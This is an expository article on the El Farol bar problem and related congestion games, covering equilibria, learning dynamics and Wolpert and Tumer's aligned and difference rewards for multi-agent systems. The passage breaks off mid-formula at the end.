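# The El Farol bar problem: how selfish agents ruin a shared resource, and how changing their rewards alters the result

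## How the bar game works

In the El Farol bar problem, many people decide at the same moment, without consulting one another, whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the game to a meeting of the American Economic Association in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used it to study how independent decision-makers share a limited resource. Roads, lunch rooms and network bandwidth have much the same structure, since each is worth using only if enough other people stay away. Players who each act in their own interest can lose most of the benefit the bar could provide, but researchers at NASA found in the late 1990s that changing each player's reward can prevent this loss.

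### Thursday night in Santa Fe

El Farol is a real bar on Canyon Road in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that once had Irish music on Thursday nights. People went if they expected few others and stayed home if they expected a crowd. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur explains that this gave him the "toy problem" he was looking for, one that was simple to state but rich in consequences.

In Arthur's version, 100 people each decide every week whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They all have the same preferences, and a bad night one week doesn't put anyone off going the next. They make no agreements and can't learn each other's plans. The only information they share is the attendance figures from past weeks.

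Suppose all 100 people trusted the same attendance forecast. If it were below 60, say 30, everyone would go, and if it were above 60, everyone would stay home, so the forecast would be wrong either way. A forecast of exactly 60 would not help, because it does not determine which 60 people should go. Arthur compares this problem to the Liar's Paradox, the puzzle of the sentence "this sentence is false".

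Arthur was criticizing economists' usual assumption that people reason deductively, working out the one correct choice from what they know. The bar game has no such choice, because there are many defensible ways to read the attendance record, and which of them is right depends on which ones everyone else is using. Arthur gives a sample record in which the most recent weeks run 76, 40, 56, 22, 35. Someone who expects last week's figure to repeat forecasts 35 and goes. Someone who expects its mirror image around 50 forecasts 65 and stays home. Someone who believes in a two-week cycle forecasts 22, and someone who believes in a five-week cycle forecasts 76. All four have the same data, and their disagreement is useful because it keeps the whole town from making the same choice.

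### Players that adapt

Arthur argued that people in such a position work by induction. They try a rule of thumb, keep it while it does well and drop it when it fails. He simulated this with 100 artificial players, each of which had several forecasting rules and followed whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance fluctuated from week to week around an average of 60.

Such players are adaptive agents. An agent is anything that makes choices, in this literature usually a small computer program. An adaptive agent changes its choices based on how earlier ones turned out. It need not be clever or know anything about the other players.

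Instead of forecasting the crowd, agents can adapt through reinforcement learning. An agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and gradually comes to favour the actions that have brought high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment* (Bell, 1999), which applies the method to the bar, stresses that such an agent learns by interacting with its surroundings and forms no explicit model of them. An agent might keep one running score for going out and another for staying home. It must also try the lower-scoring action now and then, or a single unlucky evening could keep it away for good. Programmers therefore commonly make its choices more random at the start and reduce the randomness as the scores become more reliable.

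Some newer versions of the game use language model agents as players. Each agent is a program that describes the situation in words to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and carries out the choice in the model's reply. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, kept close to Arthur's rules. Each game had three or four agents that could not communicate, and before each round the model received the number of players, the capacity and the attendance of roughly the last five to ten rounds. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, loosened the rules considerably. They placed 20 agents on a grid around a bar, let them walk in and out, and allowed neighbours to exchange messages. GPT-4o generated the behaviour of all 20 agents, but they came to behave differently because they had separate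 memories and encounters.

### What a visit is worth

Arthur did not assign numerical payoffs to good and bad evenings, but later writers did. *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, by Farago, Greenwald and Hall, uses the simplest ones. The table gives each player's payoff in this one-bar game, where the capacity is the largest attendance at which the bar is still pleasant.

| Choice | Attendance at or below capacity | Attendance above capacity |
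|---|---|---|
| Go to the bar | +1 | −1 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a player who thinks the bar has probability p of being uncrowded expects p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, from going, so going beats staying home when p is above one half. A forecast of p again defeats itself if all the players learn it, because they all stay home when p is below one half, which makes the bar certain to be uncrowded, and all go when p is above one half, which makes it certain to be crowded.

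The break-even point depends on the payoffs. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) uses U for the pleasure of an uncrowded evening and C for the displeasure of a crowded one, without fixing either value. A player should then go when p, the chance of an uncrowded evening, exceeds C/(U + C). If a crowded evening is twice as bad as an uncrowded one is good, that chance must be above two in three.

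Mori and Johnson changed the bottom row of the table so that agents earn +1 for staying home when the bar is overcrowded and −1 for staying home when it has room. A player with a given belief still has the same best choice, and the break-even point is still one half. The totals differ, however, so scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly. If everyone stays home, for example, each player gets 0 under the original table but −1 under Mori and Johnson's.

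Sources also disagree about what happens when attendance is exactly 60. Arthur calls the evening enjoyable with fewer than 60 present and has people stay home if they expect more than 60, which leaves the case of exactly 60 unsettled. Farago and colleagues, Polenakis and colleagues, Mori and Johnson, and the economist Martin Shubik (2009) all count a bar exactly at capacity as uncrowded. Takata and colleagues count it as crowded. In their game with 20 agents and a threshold of 60%, the bar becomes uncomfortable as soon as the twelfth agent is inside. The difference is a single visitor, which hardly matters among 100 players but can matter a great deal in a small game. Mori and Johnson ran some games with three agents and a capacity of one. Under the stricter rule, a single visitor would make that bar crowded, so nobody could ever have a good evening there.

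Much of the analysis of the game uses the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. One example is a week in which exactly 60 people go. None of the 60 would gain by staying home, and any one of the other 40 would lose a point by going, as the sixty-first visitor.

### The seven-night game

The one-bar game has a drawback for anyone who wants to study rewards. Its payoff jumps from good to bad at a single point, and it offers no separate measure of how well the whole population is doing. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, rebuilt it to supply both. In their seven-night game nobody stays home. Each of N agents picks one night of the coming week, all at once, and the following week they pick again. A night with x visitors produces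 a value of

x · exp(−x/c)

where exp is the exponential function and c is the capacity of each night. The factor x grows with every visitor, while exp(−x/c) shrinks as the room fills. To find where the product peaks, take its slope, (1 − x/c) · exp(−x/c). The slope is positive while x is below c, zero at x = c and negative beyond it, so a night is worth most when exactly c people come. An almost empty bar is a poor evening in this game, which is another departure from Arthur.

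The group reward, G, is the sum of the seven nights' values. It measures how well the population as a whole has used the week. The designer of the experiment chooses what each agent tries to maximize, which need not be G.

The obvious choice is the equal-share reward, which splits each night's value, x · exp(−x/c), evenly among the x visitors, so each gets exp(−x/c). Wolpert and colleagues used c = 6, which gives the following figures.

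| Visitors (x) | Value of the night | Share of each visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 |
| 12 | 1.624 | 0.135 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.018 |

Wolpert and colleagues used 168 agents, four times the 42 needed to fill the bar to capacity on all seven nights. An even spread would put 24 agents on every night, and at least one night is bound to be overcrowded. They also ran a version in which only one night of the week had any value, however many agents came on the others.

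The two right-hand columns of the table show that as attendance rises from one to six, the night's total reward climbs to its maximum while each visitor's share falls. A lone visitor receives more than twice what each of six receives. An agent rewarded with an equal share therefore seeks the emptiest night, regardless of the effect on the total.

If a thirteenth person joins a night that already has 12 visitors, the newcomer receives 0.115. The share of each of the other 12 falls from 0.135 to 0.115, a combined loss of about 0.25, so the total value of the night falls from 1.624 to 1.489. The newcomer considers only their own 0.115 and ignores the loss to the others. Economists call this loss an externality, an effect of someone's action on other people that the person doesn't take into account. Pollution is the textbook example.

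When users of a shared resource all ignore such costs, the resource can lose its value for everyone. This is the tragedy of the commons, a phrase Garrett Hardin popularized in a 1968 article in *Science*. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) use it for any case in which individual greed harms the group, and they see antitrust law as one attempt to avoid it by changing what people are rewarded for. The seven-night game with the equal-share reward fits this definition. Unlike legislators, the experimenter can replace the agents' rewards outright.

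### Two options, and many

In 1997, the physicists Challet and Zhang proposed the minority game, a two-choice version of Arthur's bar problem, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win. The group does worst when nearly everyone picks the same side, because only a few players then win.

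Challet and Zhang also gave their players less information. After each round, the players learn which side won but not by how much. A player who remembers the last three results faces eight possible histories. A strategy assigns a choice to each history, so there are 256 possible strategies. Every player draws a few of them at random and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

The minority game is closely related to both versions of the bar game. Wolpert and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own game with two "nights", one of which stands for staying home. The less popular night has a value equal to its number of visitors and the other is worth nothing, so the equal-share reward gives one point to each player in the minority. The minority game also follows from Mori and Johnson's payoffs if the capacity is set just below half the number of players, because the smaller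 group, whether goers or stayers, then wins. Dropping Arthur's 60% threshold seems to change little. Challet and Zhang reported similar results with that threshold, and *Shedding light on El Farol* goes further and argues that everything known about the minority game applies directly to the bar game.

Six years before Arthur's model, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described a similar one, in which many agents choose among resources using out-of-date information about one another's preferences. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) summarises their finding that, depending on the conditions, use of the resources settles down, swings back and forth or becomes chaotic. Unlike the minority game, the model in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) has as many options as agents. N workers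 choose among N cheap restaurants, each of which serves one customer a day and sends the rest back to work without lunch.

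## Why selfish choices waste the bar in theory

Selfish players can use the bar perfectly or waste it completely, and in the one-bar game both outcomes are Nash equilibria. With the simple payoffs of +1, −1 and 0, the result depends on whether the players have somehow settled who goes.

### Sixty regulars or a hundred coin-flippers

Suppose the same 60 people out of 100 go every week. The group collects 60 points, the most the bar can yield, and nobody gains by switching alone. Any other set of 60 would do as well, so, as Bell points out, there is one such equilibrium for each way to choose 60 people from 100, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸. Players who can't talk have no obvious way to settle on the same one. Farago and colleagues call the arrangement efficient but unfair, since the other 40 like the bar just as much and get nothing.

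An equilibrium that treats identical players identically has to involve chance, since neither everyone going nor everyone staying home is an equilibrium. A player will leave the decision to chance only if the two choices are worth the same on average. Staying home is worth 0, so going must also be worth 0, and the bar must be crowded exactly half the time for someone who goes. That person has a good evening if at most 59 of the 99 others turn up, which happens half the time when each player goes with a probability of almost exactly 0.60. The players then behave like the coin-flip baseline, in which each agent goes independently with probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents.

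Everyone now expects a payoff of 0, the same as if the bar closed. Attendance still averages 60, with a standard deviation of about five. In a typical good week about 55 people gain a point each, and in a typical bad week about 65 people lose one each. Farago and colleagues calculated the group's expected total for a range of probabilities, some of which appear here.

| Probability of going | Expected total for 100 players |
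|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40.0 |
| 0.50 | 47.8 |
| 0.54 | 41.9 |
| 0.58 | 18.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | −67.5 |

If every player went with probability p = 0.50, together they would get most of the payoff the bar can provide. But the bar would then have room about 98% of the time, so any one player could raise their expected payoff from 0.48 to about 0.96 by going every week. Every player has the same incentive, so p rises until the expected payoff from going is zero.

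The loss is so large because players ignore the harm their visits do to others. The first 60 visitors harm nobody. The sixty-first changes the evening from +1 to −1 for 60 other people, a loss of 120 points, and the sixty-second does the others no further harm. When each player goes with probability p = 0.60, there is roughly an 8% chance that exactly 60 of the other 99 are there, so on average each decision to go reduces the others' total score by nearly ten points and gains the player nothing.

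Average attendance is 60 in both equilibria, but the group earns 60 points in one and almost nothing in the other. The best-known result of Arthur's simulations, that average attendance converges to near capacity, is therefore weak evidence that the players are using the bar well. *Shedding light on El Farol* even calls this convergence trivial and says it requires no intelligence from the agents.

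*Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) also lists equilibria in which some players always go or always stay home while the rest randomize. If 20 regulars always go, for example, the other 80 must each go with probability one half. Those 80 have an expected payoff of zero and the regulars about 0.09 each, so the regulars recover very little of the bar's value while the others randomize. Bell states that no asymmetric equilibria with randomizing exist, but her proof compares two players who both randomize, at different probabilities. Whitehead agrees that this is impossible, and his additional equilibria differ because they include players who never randomize.

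### Fairness without the waste

A lottery run by an outsider would remove both the unfairness and the waste. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann, in which a device suggests an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Cigler and Faltings, in *Reaching Correlated Equilibria Through Multi-agent Learning*, motivate it with two players who compete for exclusive use of one resource. That game also has efficient but unfair equilibria and a fair but wasteful one. At the bar, the device would draw 60 names at random each week and tell each player whether to go. A player told to go expects 59 others and a good evening. A player told to stay home would be the sixty-first visitor if they went, and the bar would be too crowded. Everyone therefore obeys out of self-interest, with an expected payoff of 0.6 a week.

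Money can have a similar effect. Farago and colleagues describe a scheme, which they credit to Greenwald, Mishra and Parikh (1998), that charges an entrance fee and divides the proceeds among those who stay home. In their example, 25 players are happiest with 25 people in the bar, 50 with 50 people and 25 with 75. A fee of 0.5 produces an equilibrium in which the 50 players who prefer a crowd of 50 go. Each of them has an evening worth 1, or 0.5 after the fee, and each of the 50 at home receives 0.5.

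The same arithmetic works for the plain game of +1 and −1. With a fee of 0.4, 60 goers pay a total of 24 points, so each keeps 0.6 and each of the 40 people who stay home receives 0.6. The fee also helps players who randomize, raising their expected payoff from 0 to roughly 0.45. Their equilibrium probability of going falls from 0.60 to about 0.53, because staying home now earns points and a player needs better odds of an uncrowded bar before going is worthwhile.

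Both schemes need someone in charge, such as a mayor, or at least a trusted lottery machine. In *Coordination in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Chen and Gostoli (2013) looked for a way that players could reach an efficient and evenly shared outcome by themselves, through their social networks and their preferences about one another.

### 168 agents and seven nights

In the seven-night game, a lottery would not be enough, because agents who receive the equal-share reward seek the emptiest night. If one night has at least two more visitors than another, an agent on the busier night gains by moving. With 168 agents, the moving stops only when every night has 24. Each agent then receives about 0.018, and the whole week is worth about 3.08.

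The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. The six good nights produce 2.207 each, about 13.24 together, and the packed one adds less than a ten-millionth. Selfish agents collect 23% of that total. They would do slightly better by picking nights at random, which gives an expected total of about 3.50. Selfish agents even out the crowds, which hurts the group because once a night has more than 12 visitors, each extra one reduces its value by less than the last, so uneven crowds are better for the group than even ones.

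On a night with x people, each visitor lowers the others' shares by a total of about x/6 times the visitor's own share, so at 24 visitors the harm to others is about four times the visitor's gain. Selfish agents do this damage even though the 168 shares add up exactly to the group reward, G, because an agent's move changes many shares but the agent is rewarded only for its own.

Under the optimum, the 36 agents on good nights get 0.37 each and the 132 on the packed night get practically nothing, whereas under selfish play all 168 get 0.018 each. In any single week, selfish play therefore leaves 132 agents slightly better off and 36 much worse off, so a large majority would vote for it over the optimum. If the agents instead rotated so that each had a good night in three weeks out of 14, they would average about 0.079 a week, more than four times what they get from selfish play.

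Under equal shares, however, neither the fixed arrangement nor the rotation would last. An agent who moves from the packed night to a night with six people receives 0.311 instead of nothing. The six already there lose 0.339 between them, so the total falls by about 0.027. The next agent has nearly the same reason to move. The table shows what happens as more agents leave the packed night and spread evenly over the six good nights.

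| Visitors on each of six nights | Visitors on the seventh | Share on the six nights | Total value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 132 | 0.368 | 13.24 |
| 12 | 96 | 0.135 | 9.74 |
| 18 | 60 | 0.050 | 5.38 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.018 | 3.08 |

At every stage before the last, an agent on the seventh night still gains by leaving it. A lottery that only told agents where to go would therefore fail here, because anyone it sent to the packed night would do better to ignore it.

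Wolpert and colleagues' other version is more extreme because only one night has any value. They gave that night a weight of seven, so each visitor receives 7 · exp(−x/6) when x people attend, while visitors on other nights receive 0. The reward on the valuable night is always positive, so going there beats every alternative no matter what the others do. All 168 agents therefore go, and their total reward is 7 × 168 × exp(−28), which is less than a billionth. If only six had gone, the total would have been 15.45.

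This collapse is partly due to the assumption that the other nights are worth exactly nothing. If an agent could earn as little as 0.01 elsewhere, the valuable night would stop attracting newcomers at 39 visitors. That is still far too many, but the night would be worth about 0.41 instead of zero. In the one-bar game, the −1 for a crowded evening has a similar effect, because it makes people stay away once the bar is reliably full.

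### When the bar is big enough

None of this happens with 42 agents. Acting selfishly, they spread out at six a night, which brings every night to its maximum and gives the week a total of 15.45, the highest possible. A forty-third agent would harm the others by slightly more than it gained itself. The next table compares the selfish total with the best possible total as the population grows.

| Agents | Agents per night under selfish play | Total under selfish play | Best possible total |
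|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6 | 15.45 | 15.45 |
| 63 | 9 | 14.06 | 14.06 |
| 84 | 12 | 11.37 | 13.26 |
| 126 | 18 | 6.27 | 13.24 |
| 168 | 24 | 3.08 | 13.24 |

The waste appears only when the population is well above the bar's total capacity. With 63 agents, 50% more than the seven nights can comfortably hold, no arrangement beats an even spread. Every night is a little crowded, which is unavoidable because nobody can stay home. From about 70 agents, overcrowding one night to spare the others gives a better total. As more agents are added, the best possible total hardly changes, while the total that selfish agents reach keeps falling. Wolpert and colleagues used 168 agents, which made the test severe and accounts for much of the loss they set out to repair.

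Economists and computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium. Oh and Smith (2008), in *A Few Good Agents*, used the El Farol problem as a first test of a method for lowering it. In the seven-night game, the price of anarchy is 1 with 42 agents and about 4.3 with 168, and when only one night counts it is in the billions. In road traffic, it can't exceed 4/3 if delay on each road rises linearly with the number of cars and each driver is a negligible part of the flow. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) cite this known bound in *The route to chaos in routing games*. The bar has no such limit because its value falls exponentially with crowding.

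### Whether "tragedy of the commons" is the right name

Farago and colleagues group the bar with familiar commons problems, such as fishermen who share waters and farmers who pollute a shared water supply. Bell distinguishes it from an ordinary commons, where people overuse the resource even when they know exactly what everyone else is doing, because the harm falls mostly on others. In the one-bar game, players who could predict each other perfectly would never crowd the bar. The sixty-first visitor hurts 60 people but has a bad evening too, and would have stayed home if better informed. On this view, the crowding is a coordination failure caused by uncertainty about what others will do.

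The Kolkata restaurant problem is similar. There are enough restaurants for all the workers, and each worker only wants to eat, yet if they all choose at random, only about 37% get lunch, according to Polenakis and colleagues.

Bell also gives the case for the older name. When the players randomize, each becomes more likely to go until going is, on average, no better than staying home. Similarly, boats keep arriving at open fishing grounds until fishing pays no better than other work. Bell therefore considers the randomized equilibrium inefficiently congested in the same way as a standard public goods problem.

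A lottery that tells each agent what to do can distinguish the two problems. In the one-bar game, a trustworthy signal is enough to recover the full value because each player wants to follow it. In the seven-night game with 168 agents, most agents would disobey it. The name therefore fits the seven-night game well, but it fits the one-bar game only in its randomized equilibrium. Better information can fix the one-bar game, but the crowded seven-night game requires a change in the agents' rewards.

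### Where learning leads

An equilibrium is a state where players could settle, but adaptive agents may not reach it. Bell reports a result by Zambrano, who used the theory of Bayesian games to show that agents who update their beliefs by the rules of probability converge to the set of Nash equilibria. That set includes both the equilibrium with 60 regulars and the one where all 100 players decide at random, so the result leaves open whether the players benefit from the bar.

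Whitehead obtained a more precise result for a kind of reinforcement learner that the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth proposed in 1998. Each player has an urn of green and red balls and draws one each week, going to the bar if it is green and staying home if it is red. The player then puts the ball back and adds as many balls of the same colour as the payoff. Payoffs must be positive, or the number of balls could fall below zero, so payoffs of +1 for a good evening at the bar, 0 for staying home and −1 for a crowded evening could become 3, 2 and 1. Whitehead proved that, with probability one, the players end up at an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and the population divides into people who always go and people who almost never do.

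The proof begins with the fact that each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the random process comes to follow its average direction. That direction increases a quantity called the potential, which rises by exactly what a player gains whenever that player alone switches. The bar game has a potential because it is a congestion game, meaning that the payoff of an option depends only on how many people choose it. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the potential equals the attendance when at most 60 people go and 120 minus the attendance when more go, so it peaks at 60. The process must therefore settle at one of a finite number of resting points. Whitehead showed that the learners cannot settle at the equilibria that involve randomizing, because these are unstable.

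The instability arises because someone who goes slightly more often than the rest is part of the usual crowd, and so meets slightly fewer other people at the bar than a rare visitor does. Going is therefore a little more rewarding for that person, who then goes even more often. Rare visitors are disappointed more often and stay home more. Small differences in luck during the early weeks can thus grow into permanent habits.

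This outcome is fairly good in the one-bar game, because the sorted population uses the bar fully, if unequally. The potential function also shows why the same kind of learning would not work well in the seven-night game. Under equal shares, the potential is the sum over the nights of exp(−1/6) + exp(−2/6) and so on, with one term for each visitor. It is highest when every night has 24 people. Selfish agents who keep improving their own rewards steadily raise this potential, but they move towards an arrangement whose group reward is 3.08.

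Whitehead's theorem describes long-run behavior and puts no limit on how long players take to reach it. Farago and colleagues cite simulations by Greenwald in which no-regret learners, a different type, came close to the worthless randomized equilibrium. The two results need not conflict, because a simulation covers a limited number of weeks, and players who start out alike may stay near that equilibrium for a long time before their differences build up.

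Learners who react strongly may never settle at all. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a game inspired by El Farol in which a very large population repeatedly chooses between two options. The cost of each option rises in proportion to the number of people who choose it, so, unlike at the bar, staying away also gets worse as more people do it. If a fraction x chooses the first option this week, and all players learn at the same rate, the fraction next week is

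x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the equilibrium fraction and a measures how strongly the players react. Take b = 0.6 and start with 70% of the people on the first option. With a = 5, the next two weeks bring 58.6% and 60.3%, and the population settles down. With a = 20, they bring 24% and then 99.8%, followed by 13%. Everyone flees the crowded option at once and overcrowds the other. The equilibrium loses its stability when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is about 8.3 in this example.

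Bielawski and colleagues proved that if the two options have different cost functions and all the agents learn fast enough, the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, even when agents differ in their starting beliefs and learning rates. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Despite the chaos, the time-averaged share of the population on each option converges exactly to its equilibrium value, which proves the regularity that Arthur saw in his simulations.

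The waste again does not show up in average attendance. In this game the population's total cost in any week is proportional to b(1 − b) + (x − b)², where the first term is the cost at equilibrium and the second is the squared distance of attendance x from its equilibrium b. When attendance averages b, the average waste is therefore proportional to the variance of attendance. When the two options are identical, the equilibrium is an even split, but Chotibut and colleagues showed that in a large enough population almost everyone ends up switching from one option to the other together, at up to twice the equilibrium cost. More disorder does not always mean more waste, since Bielawski and colleagues found in numerical experiments that chaotic paths could have a lower total cost than regular cycles.

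These learners keep the same learning rate, whereas Whitehead's react less and less as their urns fill up. Bielawski and colleagues also proved that the population converges to equilibrium if all the learning rates are small enough. How small they must be depends on the size of the population, because a is proportional to both the number of people and the speed at which they learn. For any fixed learning rate, a large enough population destabilizes the equilibrium, and Chotibut and colleagues showed that even a shrinking rate does not prevent this if the population grows at the same time. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) shows that memory loss can also prevent chaos.

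## The theory of rewards that serve the group

In the seven-night game, 168 agents who maximize equal shares collect 23% of what the week could yield, and advice alone will not keep them at a better arrangement. But these agents are programs, and the experimenter chooses their rewards. Game theorists usually take the players' rewards as given and work out what the players will do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer instead ask which rewards would make the group reward, G, as high as possible, assuming only that each agent will become fairly good at maximizing whatever reward it receives.

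Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* divides this problem into three parts. First, the agents have to do well by their own rewards, which is easier if they can tell how their actions affect those rewards. Second, agents that do well by their own rewards must also do well by G. Third, a state that no single agent can improve has to be a good one, and whether it is depends on the shape of G.

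### Aligned and learnable rewards

A reward is aligned if it rises for an agent's own change of action exactly when the group reward rises. Formally, let g be the agent's reward, and let z and z′ be any two situations that differ only in what that agent does. The reward is aligned if, for every agent and every such pair,

g(z) ≥ g(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

The definition covers one agent's change at a time and ignores how that change affects the other agents' rewards. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can increase its own reward by changing its action alone. If all rewards are aligned, no agent can raise G that way either, though several agents changing together might.

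Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with the actions of all the others. Wolpert and Tumer define it as a ratio:

learnability = (average change in g when only this agent acts differently) / (average change in g when only the others act differently)

Both changes are taken as absolute values. The numerator is the signal the agent is trying to detect, and the denominator is the noise that hides it. For small changes, the ratio becomes the size of the slope of g with respect to the agent's own state, divided by the size of its slope with respect to everyone else's. This slope ratio means nothing by itself, because changing the units alters it, so it is useful only for comparing two rewards in the same situation.

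Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* illustrates both ideas with stock options. Options align employees' interests with their company's because employees gain when the share price rises. Employees of a small firm can see how their work affects the price, but those of a very large firm can't, so the incentive is much weaker there even though it is still aligned.

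An aligned reward generally has to depend on what the other agents do, because the night an agent should choose for the group's benefit depends on which nights the others choose. The designer can therefore only look for an aligned reward with as little unnecessary noise as possible.

### Why equal shares fail

Under the equal-share reward, the agents' shares add up to G, so any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise G. Wolpert and colleagues considered this property as an alternative to alignment but rejected it, because a system can have it and still drift towards the lowest possible G. A move in the bar game hardly ever raises everyone's reward, so the guarantee almost never applies. An agent who leaves the packed night for one with six visitors gains while G falls, which alignment rules out.

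In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) study rules that pay each user of a resource an amount that depends only on how many people use it. Equal sharing is the only such rule whose payments always add up to the total value. A designer who wants an aligned reward of this kind for the bar must therefore accept payments that don't always add up to that total.

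### The team reward and the difference reward

The simplest aligned reward is the team reward, which gives every agent the whole group reward, G. It is aligned by definition, but it is noisy. If an agent attends on Monday and another agent moves from Thursday to Friday, the first agent's reward changes even though Monday's attendance has not. A move by any of the other 167 agents can change an agent's reward as much as the same move by the agent itself, so its reward may fall after a good choice or rise after a bad one.

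The difference reward removes most of this noise. It is the group reward minus what the group reward would have been without this agent's action:

D = G(z) − G(z without the agent's action)

Wolpert and Tumer first called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026), game theorists know the same quantity as an agent's marginal contribution.

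In the bar game, the nights the agent did not attend are the same in both terms, so they cancel. If x people attend the agent's night, including the agent, and V(x) = x · exp(−x/c) is the value of that night, then

D = V(x) − V(x − 1)

When another agent moves from Thursday to Friday, the difference reward of an agent that attends on Monday does not change. An agent also needs only the attendance on its own night to calculate its difference reward, whereas the team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights. For their version of the problem with 168 agents, Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.

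### The proof for one agent and two nights

Wolpert and Tumer prove that the difference reward is aligned in the bar game by comparing two choices for one agent in one week. Let a be the number of other agents on night 1 and b the number of other agents on night 2. If the agent picks night 1, the group reward is

V(a + 1) + V(b) + the value of the other five nights

If it picks night 2, the group reward is

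V(a) + V(b + 1) + the value of the other five nights

The other five nights are the same in both cases. Night 1 is therefore better for the group by

[V(a + 1) − V(a)] − [V(b + 1) − V(b)]

The agent's difference reward is V(a + 1) − V(a) on night 1 and V(b + 1) − V(b) on night 2. The gap between these two rewards equals the gap in the group's reward between the two choices, so the agent prefers night 1 if and only if that choice is better for the group. The same holds for any other pair of nights.

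The argument never uses the formula for V, so the result doesn't depend on how the value of a night rises and falls. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) give the general version in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*. The subtracted term describes a world without the agent's action, so it is the same whatever the agent does and cancels when the agent compares two actions.

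The difference reward also changes the potential, a function that rises whenever one agent improves its own reward while the others stay put. Under equal shares, the potential is highest when the agents are spread evenly. Under the difference reward, the potential is G itself, so G rises by the same amount as the agent's reward. A sequence of such moves must stop because there are only finitely many arrangements.

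### From 24 a night to the best arrangement

With c = 6, the difference reward takes the following values.

| Visitors, including the agent | Value of the night | Value without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.846 | 0 | 0.846 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 2.173 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 2.207 | −0.027 |
| 12 | 1.624 | 1.759 | −0.135 |
| 13 | 1.489 | 1.624 | −0.135 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.498 | −0.058 |
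| 25 | 0.388 | 0.440 | −0.052 |

The sixth visitor still adds a little to the night's value, but the seventh slightly reduces it. The reward is lowest at around 12 or 13 visitors, then rises back towards zero because an extra visitor does little further harm to a night that is already overcrowded.

This makes an even spread of 24 agents a night unstable. Every agent then earns −0.058. An agent who moves to another night becomes its 25th visitor and earns −0.052, so both it and the group gain 0.006. Each such move strengthens the incentive to crowd, because the next agent to join the fuller night gains about 0.012, while agents on the night that lost a visitor now earn only −0.065.

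Agents stop moving when six nights have six visitors each and the other 132 agents are all on the remaining night. An agent on a six-visitor night earns 0.034. If it moved, it would earn −0.027 as the seventh visitor on another of those nights or almost nothing on the packed night, so it stays. An agent on the packed night earns a few billionths less than zero and would earn −0.027 on any other night, so it stays too.

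With 168 agents, this is the only stable arrangement, apart from which night is packed and who is on it. If two nights both had more than 12 visitors, an agent on the emptier one would gain by joining the fuller one. So at most one night can have more than 12, and that night must have at least 96. An agent's difference reward there is almost zero, which is better than on any other night with more than six visitors, so agents leave those nights. If another night had fewer than six, someone from the packed night would gain by joining it. Agents who keep making single moves that improve their own difference reward must therefore end at the best possible total, 13.24.

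### What to subtract

The proof works for any subtracted term that the agent cannot influence. Piliouras and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if their payoffs differ only by such terms, because every player then has the same incentives in both games. The designer can therefore choose the term that gives the clearest signal.

Wolpert and Tumer do this by "clamping", or replacing the agent's action in the formula for G with a fixed one. They consider having the agent stay home, attend all seven nights, or attend each night as one seventh of a visitor, which is the average action of an agent that picks nights at random. The last two are impossible in the game, but they are used only in the calculation. The table shows what one agent earns under each replacement when every night has 24 visitors, and what it would earn after moving to another night.

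| What replaces the agent's action | Reward if it stays | Reward if it moves | Attendance figures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction (team reward) | 3.077 | 3.083 | All seven nights |
| Staying home | −0.058 | −0.052 | Its own night |
| Attending every night | 0.312 | 0.318 | The other six nights |
| One seventh of each night | −0.003 | 0.003 | All seven nights |

The gain from moving is 0.006 in every row. The rewards differ in how much they fluctuate when other agents move, and therefore in how easily an agent can detect that gain.

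Among all rewards of this form, the one with the highest learnability, under fairly mild approximations, subtracts the average of G over the agent's own possible actions. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities with which the agent picks each night, the subtracted term is

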